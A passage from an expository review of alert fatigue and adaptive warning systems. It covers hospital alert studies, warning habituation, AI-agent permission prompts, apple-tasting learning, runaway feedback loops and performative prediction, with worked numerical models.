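The percentages are relative, so a clinician who accepted 20% of reminders would accept 14% if each visit brought one more. Acceptance of drug alerts also tended to fall as repeats increased, but this result was less certain because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of these alerts, so the rate had almost no room to fall.

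To test for habituation, Ancker and colleagues followed six reminders that the health centres introduced during the study. If clinicians grew used to a reminder, acceptance should have peaked early and then dropped. This happened with one of the six, a flu vaccination reminder for older patients, probably because many patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. The team concluded that the number of reminders and the share that were repeats mattered for acceptance, but a clinician's overall workload and how long they had been receiving a particular reminder did not.

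The 30% drop in acceptance does not show that clinicians read less carefully when they get more reminders. Suppose the difference between clinicians also held for a single clinician. With three reminders per visit and 20% accepted, that clinician would act on 0.60 reminders per visit. With four reminders and 14% accepted, the clinician would act on 0.56, which is almost the same. Perhaps a visit leaves time for only so many reminders, in which case hiding useless ones could free time for the others. Or perhaps the clinician read all the reminders, but the patient didn't need the extra ones.

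The finding about repeats is also ambiguous, because a reminder that a clinician dismisses may well come back at the next visit. Clinicians who dismiss many reminders would then see more repeats, whether or not the repeats affected their attention. When clinicians overrode a reminder the first time it appeared for a patient, they overrode 87.9% of its later appearances for that patient, compared with 51.9% when they had accepted it the first time.

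Other hospital evidence on the number of alerts is mixed. Ancker and colleagues cite a systematic review and a later study that found no link between how many alerts a system shows and what share people override. They also cite a chart review of interaction alerts for the blood thinner warfarin, where the only factor linked to inappropriate overrides was the number of less important alerts shown at the same time. This finding is more relevant to the case for tuning because it concerns wrong decisions and not just the override rate, although patients who set off many alerts may be harder to treat in other ways. *A Late Attempt to Involve End Users* notes that there is little evidence on how many useless alerts prescribers can tolerate.

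### Eighteen months of overrides in Seoul

A hospital's override rate can rise even when its alerts never interrupt anyone. *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* (Cha, Jung and colleagues, 2020) followed 993 doctors at a large hospital in Seoul from July 2016 to December 2017. The hospital's new record system showed alerts as a line of text under the prescription, and doctors could simply carry on. They overrode 61.9% of the 2.7 million alerts.

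The override rate began to rise at about the twelfth month. On average, a doctor's rate was 4.9 percentage points higher in the last six months than in the first twelve, and the rise was larger for doctors who received more alerts. This is consistent with the idea that doctors override more alerts when they get too many. But the system also began to show alerts more often after the first year, and the team didn't judge whether the overrides were appropriate, so the doctors may have become less attentive or the alerts may have become less useful. The hospital made no major change to the system during the study, so the results can't show whether fewer alerts would have brought the rate back down.

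### How often the warning is true

Laboratory experiments can hold the number of warnings steady and change only their positive predictive value, the share that are true. In *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (1995), Getty, Swets and colleagues gave people a tracking task while warnings appeared. Bonuses and penalties encouraged both accurate tracking and fast responses to the warnings. People responded quickly when most warnings were true. At middle-to-low predictive values, their response times split into a fast group and a slow group, and at low values most responses were slow.

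Getty and colleagues calculated that these strategies were close to the best possible for the rewards offered. A person who reacts slowly to an unreliable warning may therefore be using limited time sensibly. If so, the person's attention is not at fault, and more reliable warnings should bring faster responses.

However, the improvement would have to be large. The detector in the earlier example produced 99 true warnings and 4,995 false ones. Hiding half of the false warnings and none of the true ones would raise the predictive value only from about 2% to 4%. To reach 50%, the system would have to hide 98% of the false warnings and none of the true ones. A system that selects warnings by how often people override them can't be expected to do that, since people also override many true warnings.

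*Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* reports an experiment in which participants only partly adapted to how valid the warnings were and kept responding to invalid ones throughout.

When people can check a warning for themselves, false alarms may even make them more careful. Wiczorek and Meyer, in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, asked 72 students to decide whether a blurry grid of digits contained a 3. The grid appeared for one second, along with an automatic aid's judgment. Students gained 10 points for a correct answer and lost 10 for a wrong one. They could give up 2 points to look at the grid again.

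The aid's "target" verdicts were right 80% of the time for some students and 60% for others. Suppose a student saw nothing useful at first glance and could be certain after a second look. Following an aid that is right 80% of the time earns 6 points on average (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10), and following one that is right 60% of the time earns 2. Looking again earns 8 in both cases, which is 2 more than following the better aid and 6 more than following the worse one.

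Students did check most often with the aid that raised more false alarms, but only when the experimenters described the task as cancer screening. When they described it as sorting two kinds of tissue, students checked that aid's verdicts least. Both versions of the task used the same points, so the difference came from how serious the task seemed. Students in the cancer group also often rechecked the aid's "no target" verdicts, which were no less reliable than those of the aid with fewer false alarms. If this carries over to real warnings, removing false alarms could lead people to check less when the system is silent.

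Each student used only one aid, so the experiment compares good and bad warnings but doesn't show what happens when bad warnings improve. Most hospital alerts also fall far below 60%.

Raising the threshold to remove false alarms may not help, because the system becomes more likely to miss real hazards. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* suggests that systems prone to misses are worse for performance than those prone to false alarms. In its experiment, an aid with four false alarms for every miss improved people's accuracy and their performance on a second task.

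### The same warning again

Habituation sets in quickly. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, by Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, reports brain scans in which visual processing dropped sharply the second time a person saw a warning, and by smaller amounts after that. This may help explain why Ancker and colleagues found no sign of habituation in the New York study. They compared monthly averages, so a drop over the first few showings would be hidden inside the first month. They do cite one case of slow decline, in which doctors' response to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

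Tuning depends more on what happens after a break. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues scanned the brains and tracked the eyes of 15 people on five days in a row. Every day, the participants saw 40 computer security warnings four times each, mixed with other images, and rated how serious each warning was. Half of the warnings always looked the same, while the others changed colour, gained a symbol, or moved when they appeared.

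Within a day, participants looked at fewer points of a warning each time it appeared. Based on the team's estimate of the drop per showing, they lost about 0.76 points over a day's four showings. They regained an average of 0.37 points overnight, roughly half the loss. Each day therefore started lower than the one before, and attention declined over the week.

Vance and colleagues then tested whether people's behaviour followed the same pattern. For three working weeks, 102 students chose, installed and ranked three apps a day on their own Android phones. They used an app store that the researchers had built but presented as unconnected with the study. Before each download, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers told the students not to install any app that requested one of four risky permissions, such as deleting their photos or charging their credit card. The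 students passed a quiz on these instructions before they began. They saw fewer than five permission warnings per weekday.

| | Risky apps refused at the start | Risky apps refused after three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Warning that always looked the same | 87% | 55% |
| Warning that kept changing its look | 87% | 76% |

The number of warnings per day stayed low, and a high share of them, about 37%, listed a risky permission, so the fall is hard to explain by too many warnings or too few true ones. The students may also have learned that installing a risky app did no harm, since the researchers had made sure the apps were safe. But students who saw the changing warnings had the same experience and refused far more, so repetition must account for at least part of the difference.

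A break of a day or more made students more likely to refuse the next risky app. For the warning that always looked the same, the team's model comes to this, if one leaves out the terms that were not statistically reliable:

log odds of refusing = 2.082 − 0.027 × n + 0.787 × b

Here n is the number of warnings the student has seen so far, and b is 1 if the warning follows a break and 0 if not. The log odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of refusing to the chance of installing. At the seventieth warning, about as many as the average student saw, the model gives a 55% chance of refusing in the middle of a session and 73% straight after a break. The size of this recovery is uncertain, and the effect would narrowly miss the usual standard for statistical significance in a two-sided test.

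Breaks therefore help, but the decline in the table happened despite the students' nightly and weekend breaks. A warning that returns after months might regain more attention than one that returns the next morning, but this study covered only three weeks of regular use, so it can't show that.

Tuning could also give people a rest from a warning by removing others that look like it. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (Korka, Salehzadeh Niksirat and Cherubini, 2023) reviews experiments in which people who recognised a warning from one website paid less attention to a similar one on another. If an AI agent shows every permission request in the same layout, a developer who approves dozens of harmless requests may get used to the layout and miss a dangerous command inside it. Hiding the harmless requests would slow this habituation, but so would giving dangerous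 commands their own layout, without hiding anything.

### When a hospital removes alerts

A before-and-after study should be able to show whether hospital staff read alerts more when there are fewer of them, but few studies have measured how people respond to the alerts that remain. Ancker and colleagues cite one from a children's hospital, where pharmacists overrode 93% of alerts before the hospital retired irrelevant drug interaction alerts and 86% afterward.

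The override rate could have fallen without any change in the pharmacists' attention. Suppose they saw 1,000 alerts, overrode 930 and heeded 70. If the hospital then removed 500 alerts that they always overrode, they would see 500, override 430 and heed the same 70. The override rate would fall from 93% to 86%. Removing alerts that everyone overrides lowers the rate because it subtracts the same number from the overrides and from the total.

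Testing whether attention recovers requires tracking the same alerts and comparing how many people heed them before and after other alerts are removed. The New York trial that hid shingles vaccine reminders comes close to this test. Clinicians had almost never responded to the kind of reminder it hid, so hiding those reminders should have had little direct effect on the total number they engaged with. If seeing 42% fewer reminders had made clinicians more attentive to the rest, they should have engaged with more reminders each week, but they engaged with slightly fewer.

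Switching the model on and off every other week left little time for habits to change. The trial also reduced only one of more than a hundred alerts that interrupted clinicians. A larger and longer reduction might do more. Clinicians may also have paid closer attention to other alerts, but the team didn't report whether they did.

Other reports of alert reduction provide less evidence about attention. Vanderbilt's Clickbusters programme cut unnecessary alerts by 15%, but that figure measures only the volume of alerts. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes an academic medical centre that cut its alerts by 75% and saw "improved provider acceptance", but it gives no acceptance rate, and the rate would have risen without any change in attention if the centre removed alerts that people ignored. *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* describes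 a hospital that surveyed its physicians about 35 types of alert and then removed two that it considered unimportant for safety. A survey of this kind shows which alerts annoy people, but not whether they read the others more carefully afterwards.

### Fewer prompts in the permission experiment

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* offers a more direct comparison because its three groups supervised the same 18 actions, seven of them unrequested, but saw different numbers of prompts.

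| | Participant decided on every action | Model allowed some actions | Participant's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Share of prompts about unrequested actions | 39% | 70% | 52% |
| Unrequested actions approved when prompted | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

Participants who wrote their own rules, and so saw fewer prompts, blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer of the unrequested actions than those who decided on everything, after adjustment for the order of the actions and differences between them. If fewer prompts made people more careful, they should have blocked more. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 by hand and their rules allowed 15 automatically, so the rules were not the main reason for the difference.

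Differences in which actions triggered a prompt could explain part of the gap in approval rates. Someone who had set a "never" rule for reading private data wasn't prompted about it, so the most cautious decisions are missing from the 66.8%. But this can't explain the whole gap. The rules settled 46 of the group's 245 unrequested actions without a prompt. Even if participants had been prompted about all 46 and refused every one, they would have approved 54% of the total, still more than either of the other groups.

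The group with the model is the better test of whether people answer more carefully when prompts are more accurate. That group saw little more than half as many prompts as the group that saw all 18, and 70% of its prompts should have been refused, compared with 39% in the other group. Its participants still approved 46.1% of the unrequested actions, no smaller a share than the other group approved.

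They did spend longer on each decision, about 12 seconds per prompt compared with 8. They may have read more carefully, or the prompts the model left them may only have been harder to answer. With 34 and 44 people in the two groups, the experiment could easily have missed a modest improvement.

These results are evidence against the idea that attention automatically recovers whenever people see fewer prompts, but they don't test a system that learns from overrides. Participants wrote the rules before the agent did anything, and the model's decisions were fixed in advance. The participants also had little fatigue to recover from, since the study took about 11 minutes and nobody saw more than 18 prompts. A developer who has clicked through thousands of prompts has more attention to regain, and might regain some if a trained system hid the harmless prompts for several weeks. That developer would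 also see fewer examples of what the agent does.

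## How the feedback loop is modelled and where it settles

Users' attention affects which warnings an adaptive system keeps, and those warnings may in turn affect users' attention. A simplified model, not taken from a published study, illustrates what can happen when both change.

### An override threshold

Take one class of warnings, such as the prompts an AI agent shows before it deletes files. Call its harm rate h and its catch rate c. Assume that users override the warning whenever the action is harmless. They then heed it only when an action is harmful and they notice, so

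override rate = 1 − h × c

With a harm rate of 2% and a catch rate of 50%, users heed 1 warning in 100 and override the other 99.

Suppose the system suppresses any class whose override rate reaches a threshold θ. It keeps a class only if

h × c > 1 − θ

If θ is 95%, users have to heed more than 5 warnings in every 100. A class with a harm rate of 5% or less can't pass this test, even if users catch every harmful action.

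A designer could compare costs instead. Let L be the damage done when a harmful action goes ahead, and k the cost of one interruption in the same units. On average a warning prevents damage of h × c × L, so it is worth showing if

h × c > k / L

The two rules agree only when 1 − θ = k / L, or L = k / (1 − θ). When θ is 95%, L is 20k, so using the override rule amounts to treating every harm as equally bad as 20 interruptions.

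That may be about right for a misplaced file. But suppose an action could wipe a company's live database, a loss as bad as 100,000 interruptions. The cost rule keeps this warning even if users stop only one such action in every 50,000 warnings. The override rule drops it, because users override it 99.998% of the time. For harms worth fewer than 20 interruptions, the override rule can instead keep warnings whose interruptions outweigh the harm they prevent.

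### One rule, two outcomes

Now take three classes of 1,000 prompts each, and keep the threshold at 95%.

| | Rare danger | Occasional danger | Frequent danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm rate | 0.1% | 2% | 8% |
| Harmful actions | 1 | 20 | 80 |
| Override rate with tired users (c = 13.6%) | 99.99% | 99.7% | 98.9% |
| Override rate with attentive users (c = 90%) | 99.9% | 98.2% | 92.8% |

Anthropic's paid testers refused 13.6% of the planted dangerous commands. The 90% figure is an assumption about what rested users might do.

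With all the warnings on, tired users stop about 14 of the 101 harmful actions and miss about 87. They override each of the three classes of warning more than 95% of the time, so a system that reviews the classes together suppresses them all, and all 101 actions go through.

A system that adapts more slowly might suppress the two most overridden classes first and then wait until the next review. Users would see a third as many prompts. If their catch rate rose to 90% before that review, the override rate for the third class would fall to 92.8%, and the system would keep showing warnings for it. Users would stop 72 of the 80 harmful actions in that class and miss 8. Another 21 would go through in the two suppressed classes, for a total of 29 missed.

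Both cases have the same threshold and dangers, but the difference in when reviews happen reduces the number of missed actions from 101 to 29. Both results are also self-sustaining. In the first, users see no prompts, so they can't give a response that would bring one back. In the second, the remaining class stays as long as users catch more than 62.5% of its harmful actions, since 8% × 62.5% = 5%.

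If the catch rate recovered only to 40%, users would stop 32 of the 80 harmful actions, more than twice as many as they stopped with all three warnings on. But the override rate would be 96.8%, so the system would still suppress the class. Once its catch rate passes about 17%, the third warning alone protects people better than all three did, but the rule still removes it if the rate is below 62.5%.

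The good outcome requires attention to recover a lot, and the evidence that it does is weak. Calling the outcome good also assumes that all harms count equally. If the one harmful action in the first class is the deleted database, a system that misses 29 harmful actions may be worse than one that misses 87, because tired users under the second system had at least a small chance of stopping the deletion.

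The model does not include users' refusals of harmless actions. If tired users refused 5% of these actions, even the rare class would have an override rate just under 95%, and the system would keep all three classes. It would keep them mainly because of these refusals, which have little to do with how much danger the warnings prevent.

### Feedback only from the warnings shown

The system described so far uses exact override rates. A real system has to estimate them from a limited number of responses, and it gets no responses to warnings it has hidden. Computer scientists call this kind of problem "apple tasting", because a person can find out whether an apple is bad only by tasting it.

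*Ambiguous Online Learning* (2025) defines the problem as a series of rounds in which a learner sees a case and predicts 0 or 1. Any wrong prediction counts as a mistake, but the learner finds out the right answer only if it predicted 1. For a warning system, 1 means "dangerous, so warn" and 0 means "harmless, so stay silent". *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2024), which credits the idea to Helmbold and colleagues, mentions spam filtering as a common example.

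A system that relies only on past responses can suppress warnings about real dangers. Suppose it suppresses a class of warnings after 20 harmless actions in a row. If the harm rate is 2%, the chance that the first 20 actions are all harmless is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. The system would then hide the class and never learn that it contained real dangers. Even with a harm rate of 8%, this would happen 19% of the time.

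The usual remedy is exploration, which means sometimes warning to learn. Suppose the system shows the warning it would otherwise hide in a random 5% of cases. Over 10,000 actions with a harm rate of 2%, it would show about 500 warnings, of which about 10 would concern harmful actions and 490 would be false alarms. Warning every time would produce 9,800 false alarms. If the system learned whether each of the 500 actions was harmful, it could estimate the harm rate reasonably well.

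Exploration can be systematic instead of random. Suppose a designer has ten candidate rules for recognising danger, and one of them is always right. The system warns whenever any remaining rule flags an action as dangerous. If the action turns out harmless, the system discards every rule that flagged it. It never discards the correct rule, so it never misses a danger. Each false alarm removes at least one wrong rule, so there are at most nine false alarms.

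This example is much simpler than the general problem, in which the set of rules may be infinite. Most earlier algorithms for apple tasting made some of their choices at random, and researchers did not know whether randomness was necessary. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* proves that any set of rules that can be learned in the easiest standard setting can also be learned without randomness when feedback is one-sided.

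If no candidate is always right, the learner has to aim lower. *Apple Tasting* (2023) then uses a measure called regret:

regret = the learner's mistakes − the mistakes of the best single rule in the set

A set of rules is learnable if some algorithm's expected regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that the average number of extra mistakes per round shrinks towards zero.

These results only partly apply to warnings, because the theory counts a miss and a false alarm as one mistake each. For a class with a harm rate of 2%, never warning is wrong 20 times in 1,000 and always warning is wrong 980 times, so never warning counts as better. A safety system would have to give misses more weight, as the cost rule does.

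The theory also assumes that a warning reveals whether an action is harmful, but an adaptive system usually records only whether the user clicked past the warning. Exploration supplies the missing responses but can't make them accurate. Among the 500 exploratory warnings, tired users would stop only one or two of the 10 harmful actions, so the system would estimate the harm rate at about 0.3% instead of 2%. In the example with ten rules, a single careless override of a correct warning would make the system discard the correct rule, possibly permanently.

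*Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) studies a learner that can choose which case to judge next from a known collection. A live warning system can't do this because it doesn't control the order in which actions arrive. A hospital reviewing stored prescriptions could, and it might start with the cases from which it would learn the most about its rules.

### Small differences that grow

A system that learns only from the cases it selects can turn a slight difference between two groups into a total one. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) prove this in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* for software that decides where to send police. Officers discover crimes only in the places they visit, and the software uses those discoveries to decide where to send them next.

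The team models the software as an urn of red and black balls, one colour for each of two areas:

1. Each day the software draws a ball at random, sends an officer to the area of that colour and puts the ball back.
2. If the officer discovers a crime, the software adds another ball of the same colour.

The share of red balls is the software's estimate of how much of the crime happens in the red area. Even if the two areas have equal crime rates, the share settles at a random value instead of the correct value of half. The number of balls of each colour at the start determines how likely each value is. If there is one of each, every final share is equally likely.

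If the rates differ, the area with more crime eventually gets every visit. Suppose the officer discovers a crime on 10% of visits to the red area and 11% of visits to the black one. When the software adds a ball, the chance that it is red is

(red balls × 10%) / (red balls × 10% + black balls × 11%)

With equal numbers of balls, the chance is 47.6%. When red balls make up 20% of the urn, it is 18.5%. The chance is always lower than the current share of red balls, so that share keeps drifting towards zero.

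Ensign and colleagues also simulated two districts of Oakland, California, using past incident counts and estimates of drug use. The first district should have received 56.7% of the police, but the software eventually sent all of them there.

Crimes that residents report can reduce the problem, because they enter the records no matter where the officer is sent. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, the formula gives the first Oakland district about 60% of the police, which is much closer to the correct share of 56.7% but still too high.

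The team corrects the estimates by discarding some of the discoveries. If the software sends the officer to one area 90% of the time and to the other 10% of the time, it ignores 90% of the crimes discovered in the first area and 10% of those discovered in the second. In the simulations, the estimates then moved to the correct rates. The correction assumes that discoveries and reports reflect the true amount of crime, and the team warns that it may fail when they don't.

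A warning system that used raw counts could run away in the same way. A hospital might cap the total number of alerts and divide them among alert types according to how many times clinicians have heeded each type. If clinicians heed one type 10% of the time and another 11%, the second would eventually take up the whole allotment, although the first is almost as useful.

Override rates avoid this error because they divide by the number of warnings shown. If clinicians heed 9 of 90 alerts of one type and 1 of 10 of another, both types have an override rate of 90%. But a hospital that stops showing an alert can no longer measure its override rate. Incident reports and reviews of patients' records could then serve the same purpose as the residents' reports, because they can reveal harm whether or not an alert appeared.

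### Retraining until nothing changes

Many systems use a trained model instead of counts, and their owners retrain it as new data come in. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) study where this process ends if the predictions change the data, and they call such predictions performative. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

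The paper describes retraining as a cycle in which the owner fits a model to the current data, puts it to use, and then fits the next model to the data that result. A model is "performatively stable" if retraining on the data its use produces returns the same model. It is "performatively optimal" if no other model would have a lower average error when each is measured on the data that its own use produces.

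The paper shows the difference with a biased coin. Each toss has a known feature x, which is either 1 or −1. The model has one adjustable number, m, and both the prediction and the real chance of heads depend on it:

predicted chance of heads = ½ + m × x

real chance of heads = ½ + μ × x + ε × m × x

Here μ is the coin's own bias, and ε sets how strongly the prediction influences the toss. Suppose both are 0.2 and m starts at 0. For x = 1, the real chance of heads is 70%, so retraining sets m to 0.2. That prediction raises the real chance to 74%, so the next retraining sets m to 0.24. The third sets it to 0.248, and m eventually settles at μ / (1 − ε) = 0.25, where the predicted and real chances of heads are both 75%.

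The optimal value is μ / (1 − 2ε), or 0.333. The model then predicts 83.3% when the real chance is only 76.7%, but its average squared error is 0.183, slightly lower than the 0.188 where retraining settles. The exaggerated predictions make the coin more one-sided, and a one-sided coin is easier to predict. Retraining never reaches this optimum because each round fits the existing data without accounting for how the new predictions will change the coin.

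Neither the stable point nor the optimal point has to be safe. If users override every warning, a model that predicts overrides has zero error when it predicts that they always will. Such a model would be stable, and optimal by its own measure, even though users caught none of the dangers.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles at a single stable point if

ε < γ / β

In the general case, ε measures how far the data can shift when the model changes. γ is a lower bound on how sharply the training error curves upward around its lowest point, and β is an upper bound on how quickly the slope of that error changes as the model or the data change. For a forecast of a single number judged by squared error, γ and β are equal, so the condition becomes ε < 1, meaning that the data must move less than the forecast did. If a 10-point change in the forecast shifts the outcome by 4 points,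 the next retraining changes the forecast by 4 points, the one after that by 1.6, and the changes shrink toward zero.

Without this condition, retraining may never settle. In the paper's example, the outcome is 0 when the forecast is at least ½ and 1 when it is lower, so the forecast alternates between 1 and 0 with each retraining, forever.

An override threshold also causes sudden jumps. If the estimated override rate rises from 94.9% to 95.1%, the system hides a whole class of warnings. The guarantee of a single stable point therefore doesn't apply to a threshold rule. In the three-class example, the same rule had two stable points, one with 29 missed harmful actions and one with 101.

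Perdomo and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, the stable and optimal models are close together when the data respond only weakly to the model. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that the two can also be far apart, and they develop methods that search for the optimal model directly. Khorsandi, Gupta, Mofakhami and co-workers (2024) show in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that including data from earlier rounds when retraining lets the process settle in a wider range of problems. Older data could also help an adaptive warning because they include responses to warnings that the system has since hidden.

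### When a successful warning looks unnecessary

A warning that prevents harm also changes the data. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) studies risk scores that lead staff to intervene. A score updated on the resulting data no longer gives the right probabilities, because the data include the effect of the interventions.

Suppose a model flags 1,000 patients who each have a 20% risk of a medical crisis, and the alert leads staff to prevent half of the crises. The hospital shows alerts only for risks above 15% and retrains the model once a year on the latest year's records. In the first year there are 100 crises instead of 200, so the retrained model estimates the risk at 10% and the alert disappears. The next year there are 200 crises, so retraining raises the estimate to 20% and the alert returns. The alert keeps alternating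 in this way, on one year and off the next.

This loop corrects itself, but 100 avoidable crises occur each time the alert disappears. The correction is possible because the hospital records crises whether or not an alert appeared. A system that learned only from overrides would have no such record, so the alert would stay hidden.

### When a model's mistakes become its data

In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) simulated a feedback loop in which a model that predicts which intensive care patients will die gets worse with each update. If the model wrongly predicts death and the doctor believes it, the patient may receive palliative care instead of treatment, and die as a result. The death then enters the records as a correct prediction. The next version of the model learns from that record and makes more such mistakes.

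The team used records of 31,269 intensive care patients from a Boston hospital, about 10% of whom had died. It set the model's initial false positive rate at 20%, so the model wrongly predicted death for a fifth of the patients who would survive. In the simulation, each wrong prediction of death that the doctor trusted changed the patient's recorded outcome from survival to death.

The records can go wrong as early as the first round. Out of 1,000 patients, 100 would die and 900 would survive, but the model would wrongly predict death for 180 of the 900. If doctors trusted every prediction, the records would show 280 deaths, almost two thirds of them due to the model's errors. If doctors trusted half of the predictions, the records would show 190 deaths.

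With full trust, the false positive rate kept rising as the team updated the model. The area under the curve hardly changed, because the model still ranked patients in roughly the same order while it classified more of them as terminal. A hospital that monitored only the area under the curve would not notice the rise in false positives.

Adam and colleagues also compared several ways of updating the model:

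- Without the feedback loop, a model updated every year did much better than one trained on the earliest records and never updated. With the loop, the model that was never updated did better.
- Updates that used all the data, including the original training records, raised the false positive rate the least. Retraining on only the past year's data was among the worst methods.
- Doctors who relied partly on their own judgment slowed the decline. When they trusted the model less as its false positive rate rose, this helped with one type of model but not with another.
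- The best of the repairs was to leave out every new record for which the model had predicted death. Removing only its least confident predictions worked less well than removing a similar number at random.

The last result is surprising because low-confidence predictions should be the most likely to be wrong. The team had assumed that the model's confidence matched how often it was right, which may not have been true.

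The simulations modelled doctors' trust as a simple probability, and no patient's treatment changed. The false positive rate of 20% was also high compared with the 10% of patients who died. Adam and colleagues call the study a worst-case analysis. Colacci (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, considers retraining after hospitals start using a model, and also suggests removing outcomes that the model may have influenced.

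In *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) used a second set of simulations to study design choices that speed up or slow down the decline. In all but one comparison, they assumed that all decisions were automatic, so every false positive changed a record.

The threshold that performs best at first can be a poor choice for a system that learns from its own effects. Developers often choose the threshold with the best F1 score, which combines the share of real cases a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right. On the intensive care data, this threshold produced a false positive rate of 19%. Another threshold, with a slightly lower initial F1 score, had a rate of 9%, and the model using it was better on average after a few years of updates.

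Complex models also declined faster. At an initial false positive rate of 20%, a neural network with four hidden layers lost much more accuracy than a simple logistic regression, because the network was better at learning the false records. At 10%, the difference was unclear.

Frequent updates did little extra damage as long as the team kept the old data. They did more damage when the team used a sliding window, in which new records replace old ones, because the false records soon made up a larger share of the data. This is relevant to systems such as the shingles model, which retrains every day.

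Correcting errors after the fact worked better than preventing a similar number with a stricter threshold. The team compared a model with a 20% false positive rate, where someone corrected a random half of the errors, with a model that had a stricter threshold, a 10% rate and no corrections. Both put about the same number of false records into the first update, but the first model declined less. This was partly because random corrections removed errors of every kind, while the stricter threshold removed only borderline ones.

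### How far the simulations fit warnings

The simulated model errs by raising too many alarms, whereas an adaptive warning errs by staying silent. Adam and colleagues say that their results hold in reverse if false negatives change the records instead. A warning system would then classify a dangerous action as harmless, hide the warning, and record the action as harmless because nobody objected.

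Suppose each new version of such a system recognises 80% of the actions labelled dangerous in its training records, and the dangerous actions it misses are labelled harmless in the next version's records. The first version recognises 80% of the actions that are really dangerous, the second 64% and the fifth 33%. Each version would still recognise 80% of the actions labelled dangerous in its own records, so its measured accuracy would not fall.

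This chain breaks if the system leaves hidden cases out of its training data instead of labelling them harmless. The records then have a gap, which is the problem apple tasting describes. A designer can tell which model applies to a system by checking what it records when it doesn't warn.

Exploration can fill gaps in the records, but the designer has to remove or correct false labels. The researchers who ran the simulations reject any random exploration in hospitals, arguing that clinicians would lose trust in a model that treated two similar patients differently. They also consider urn models a poor fit for clinical prediction, because a clinical model bases its predictions on each patient's individual features and not only on how common a disease is.

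### Better users, worse-looking warnings

An override rate can rise even when the detector, the threshold and the users' attention stay the same. *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, by Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, explains that the positive predictive value of a warning depends partly on how common the danger is. People who work more carefully make the danger less common, so a larger share of their warnings are false.

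Suppose two operators each run a machine for 1,000 hours. The detector catches 90% of faults and raises a false alarm in 5% of the hours without a fault. The first operator lets a fault develop in 100 of the hours, and the second in 10.

| | Less careful operator | More careful operator |
|---|---|---|
| Hours with a fault | 100 | 10 |
| True warnings | 90 | 9 |
| False alarms | 45 | about 50 |
| Positive predictive value | 67% | 15% |

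A careful operator has good reason to override more warnings. In an experiment with a process control task, people's actions changed how often the events behind the warnings occurred, and therefore how useful the warnings were.

In the three-class model, this can remove a warning from a team because its work has improved. Suppose the team halves the harm rate in the third class from 8% to 4%, while still catching 90% of the harmful actions. The override rate rises from 92.8% to 96.4%, and the system suppresses the class. If the team's work later gets worse, the harm rate rises again with no warning to show it. A fixed threshold can't distinguish a class that was never dangerous from one that careful work has made safe.

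Tuning that makes warnings more reliable can also change how people respond when there is no warning. Wiczorek and colleagues had 60 students look for the digit 3 in blurred images, as a stand-in for threats in airport luggage. A red cue meant "threat" and a green one meant "no threat". In two of the groups, the green cue was right 90% of the time, but the red cue was right 75% of the time in one group and 95% in the other. Of these two groups, only the one with the more reliable red cue became more willing to answer "no threat" when the cue was green.

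A system that removes false alarms may therefore lead users to rely more on its silence, even if that silence is no more trustworthy than before. The experiment differed from everyday warnings in that half of the images contained a target, the students always saw a cue of one colour or the other, and they learned after every answer whether they were right. Most real warnings are also far less reliable than 75%, so users may need to see a large improvement before they begin to trust the silence.

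The three-class model leaves this effect out because it assumes users catch nothing without a warning. If users checked for themselves, they would catch some of the 21 harmful actions that the model lets through in the two hidden classes. At the rates in Lyell and colleagues' prescribing experiment, they would miss about 10 of the 21 if they knew the software made no checks, and about 16 if they expected it to warn them.

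## Whose overrides the system learns from

The models so far treat users as one group with a single override rate. Real users differ in how many warnings they see, how often they override them and how much they stand to lose. When a system learns from everyone's responses, some people's habits can decide how well other people are protected. This can happen in four ways:

- Heavy users see the most warnings, so they supply most of the responses.
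- A pooled rule follows the majority, even if a minority relies on the warning.
- A personal rule takes the most warnings away from the people who dismiss the most.
- The person who overrides a warning may not be the person who gets hurt.

### One rule for experts and novices

Suppose 1,000 people each see a warning once, and 98% of the experts and 70% of the novices override it.

| | Experts | Novices | Everyone |
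|---|---|---|---|
| People | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Overrides | 882 | 70 | 952 |
| Warnings heeded | 18 | 30 | 48 |
| Override rate | 98% | 70% | 95.2% |

A system that suppresses any warning with an override rate of 95% or more removes this one for both groups. Novices make up a tenth of the users but account for 30 of the 48 times someone heeded the warning. If 110 of the 1,000 users were novices instead of 100, the pooled rate would be 94.9% and the system would keep the warning for everyone, even though no one's risk had changed.

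Heavy use by one group can produce the same result even when the groups are equal in size. Suppose there are 500 experts and 500 novices, and each expert sees ten warnings while each novice sees one. The experts then supply 5,000 of the 5,500 responses. The pooled override rate is 95.5%, so the warning disappears, even though half the users heed it 30% of the time. Averaging each person's own override rate would give 84%, and the warning would stay. That correction doesn't help in the first example, where everyone saw one warning and the experts outnumbered the novices.

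Neither example shows whether the novices' caution was useful. If the warnings they heeded were all false alarms, removing them did no harm.

### Who supplies the responses in hospitals

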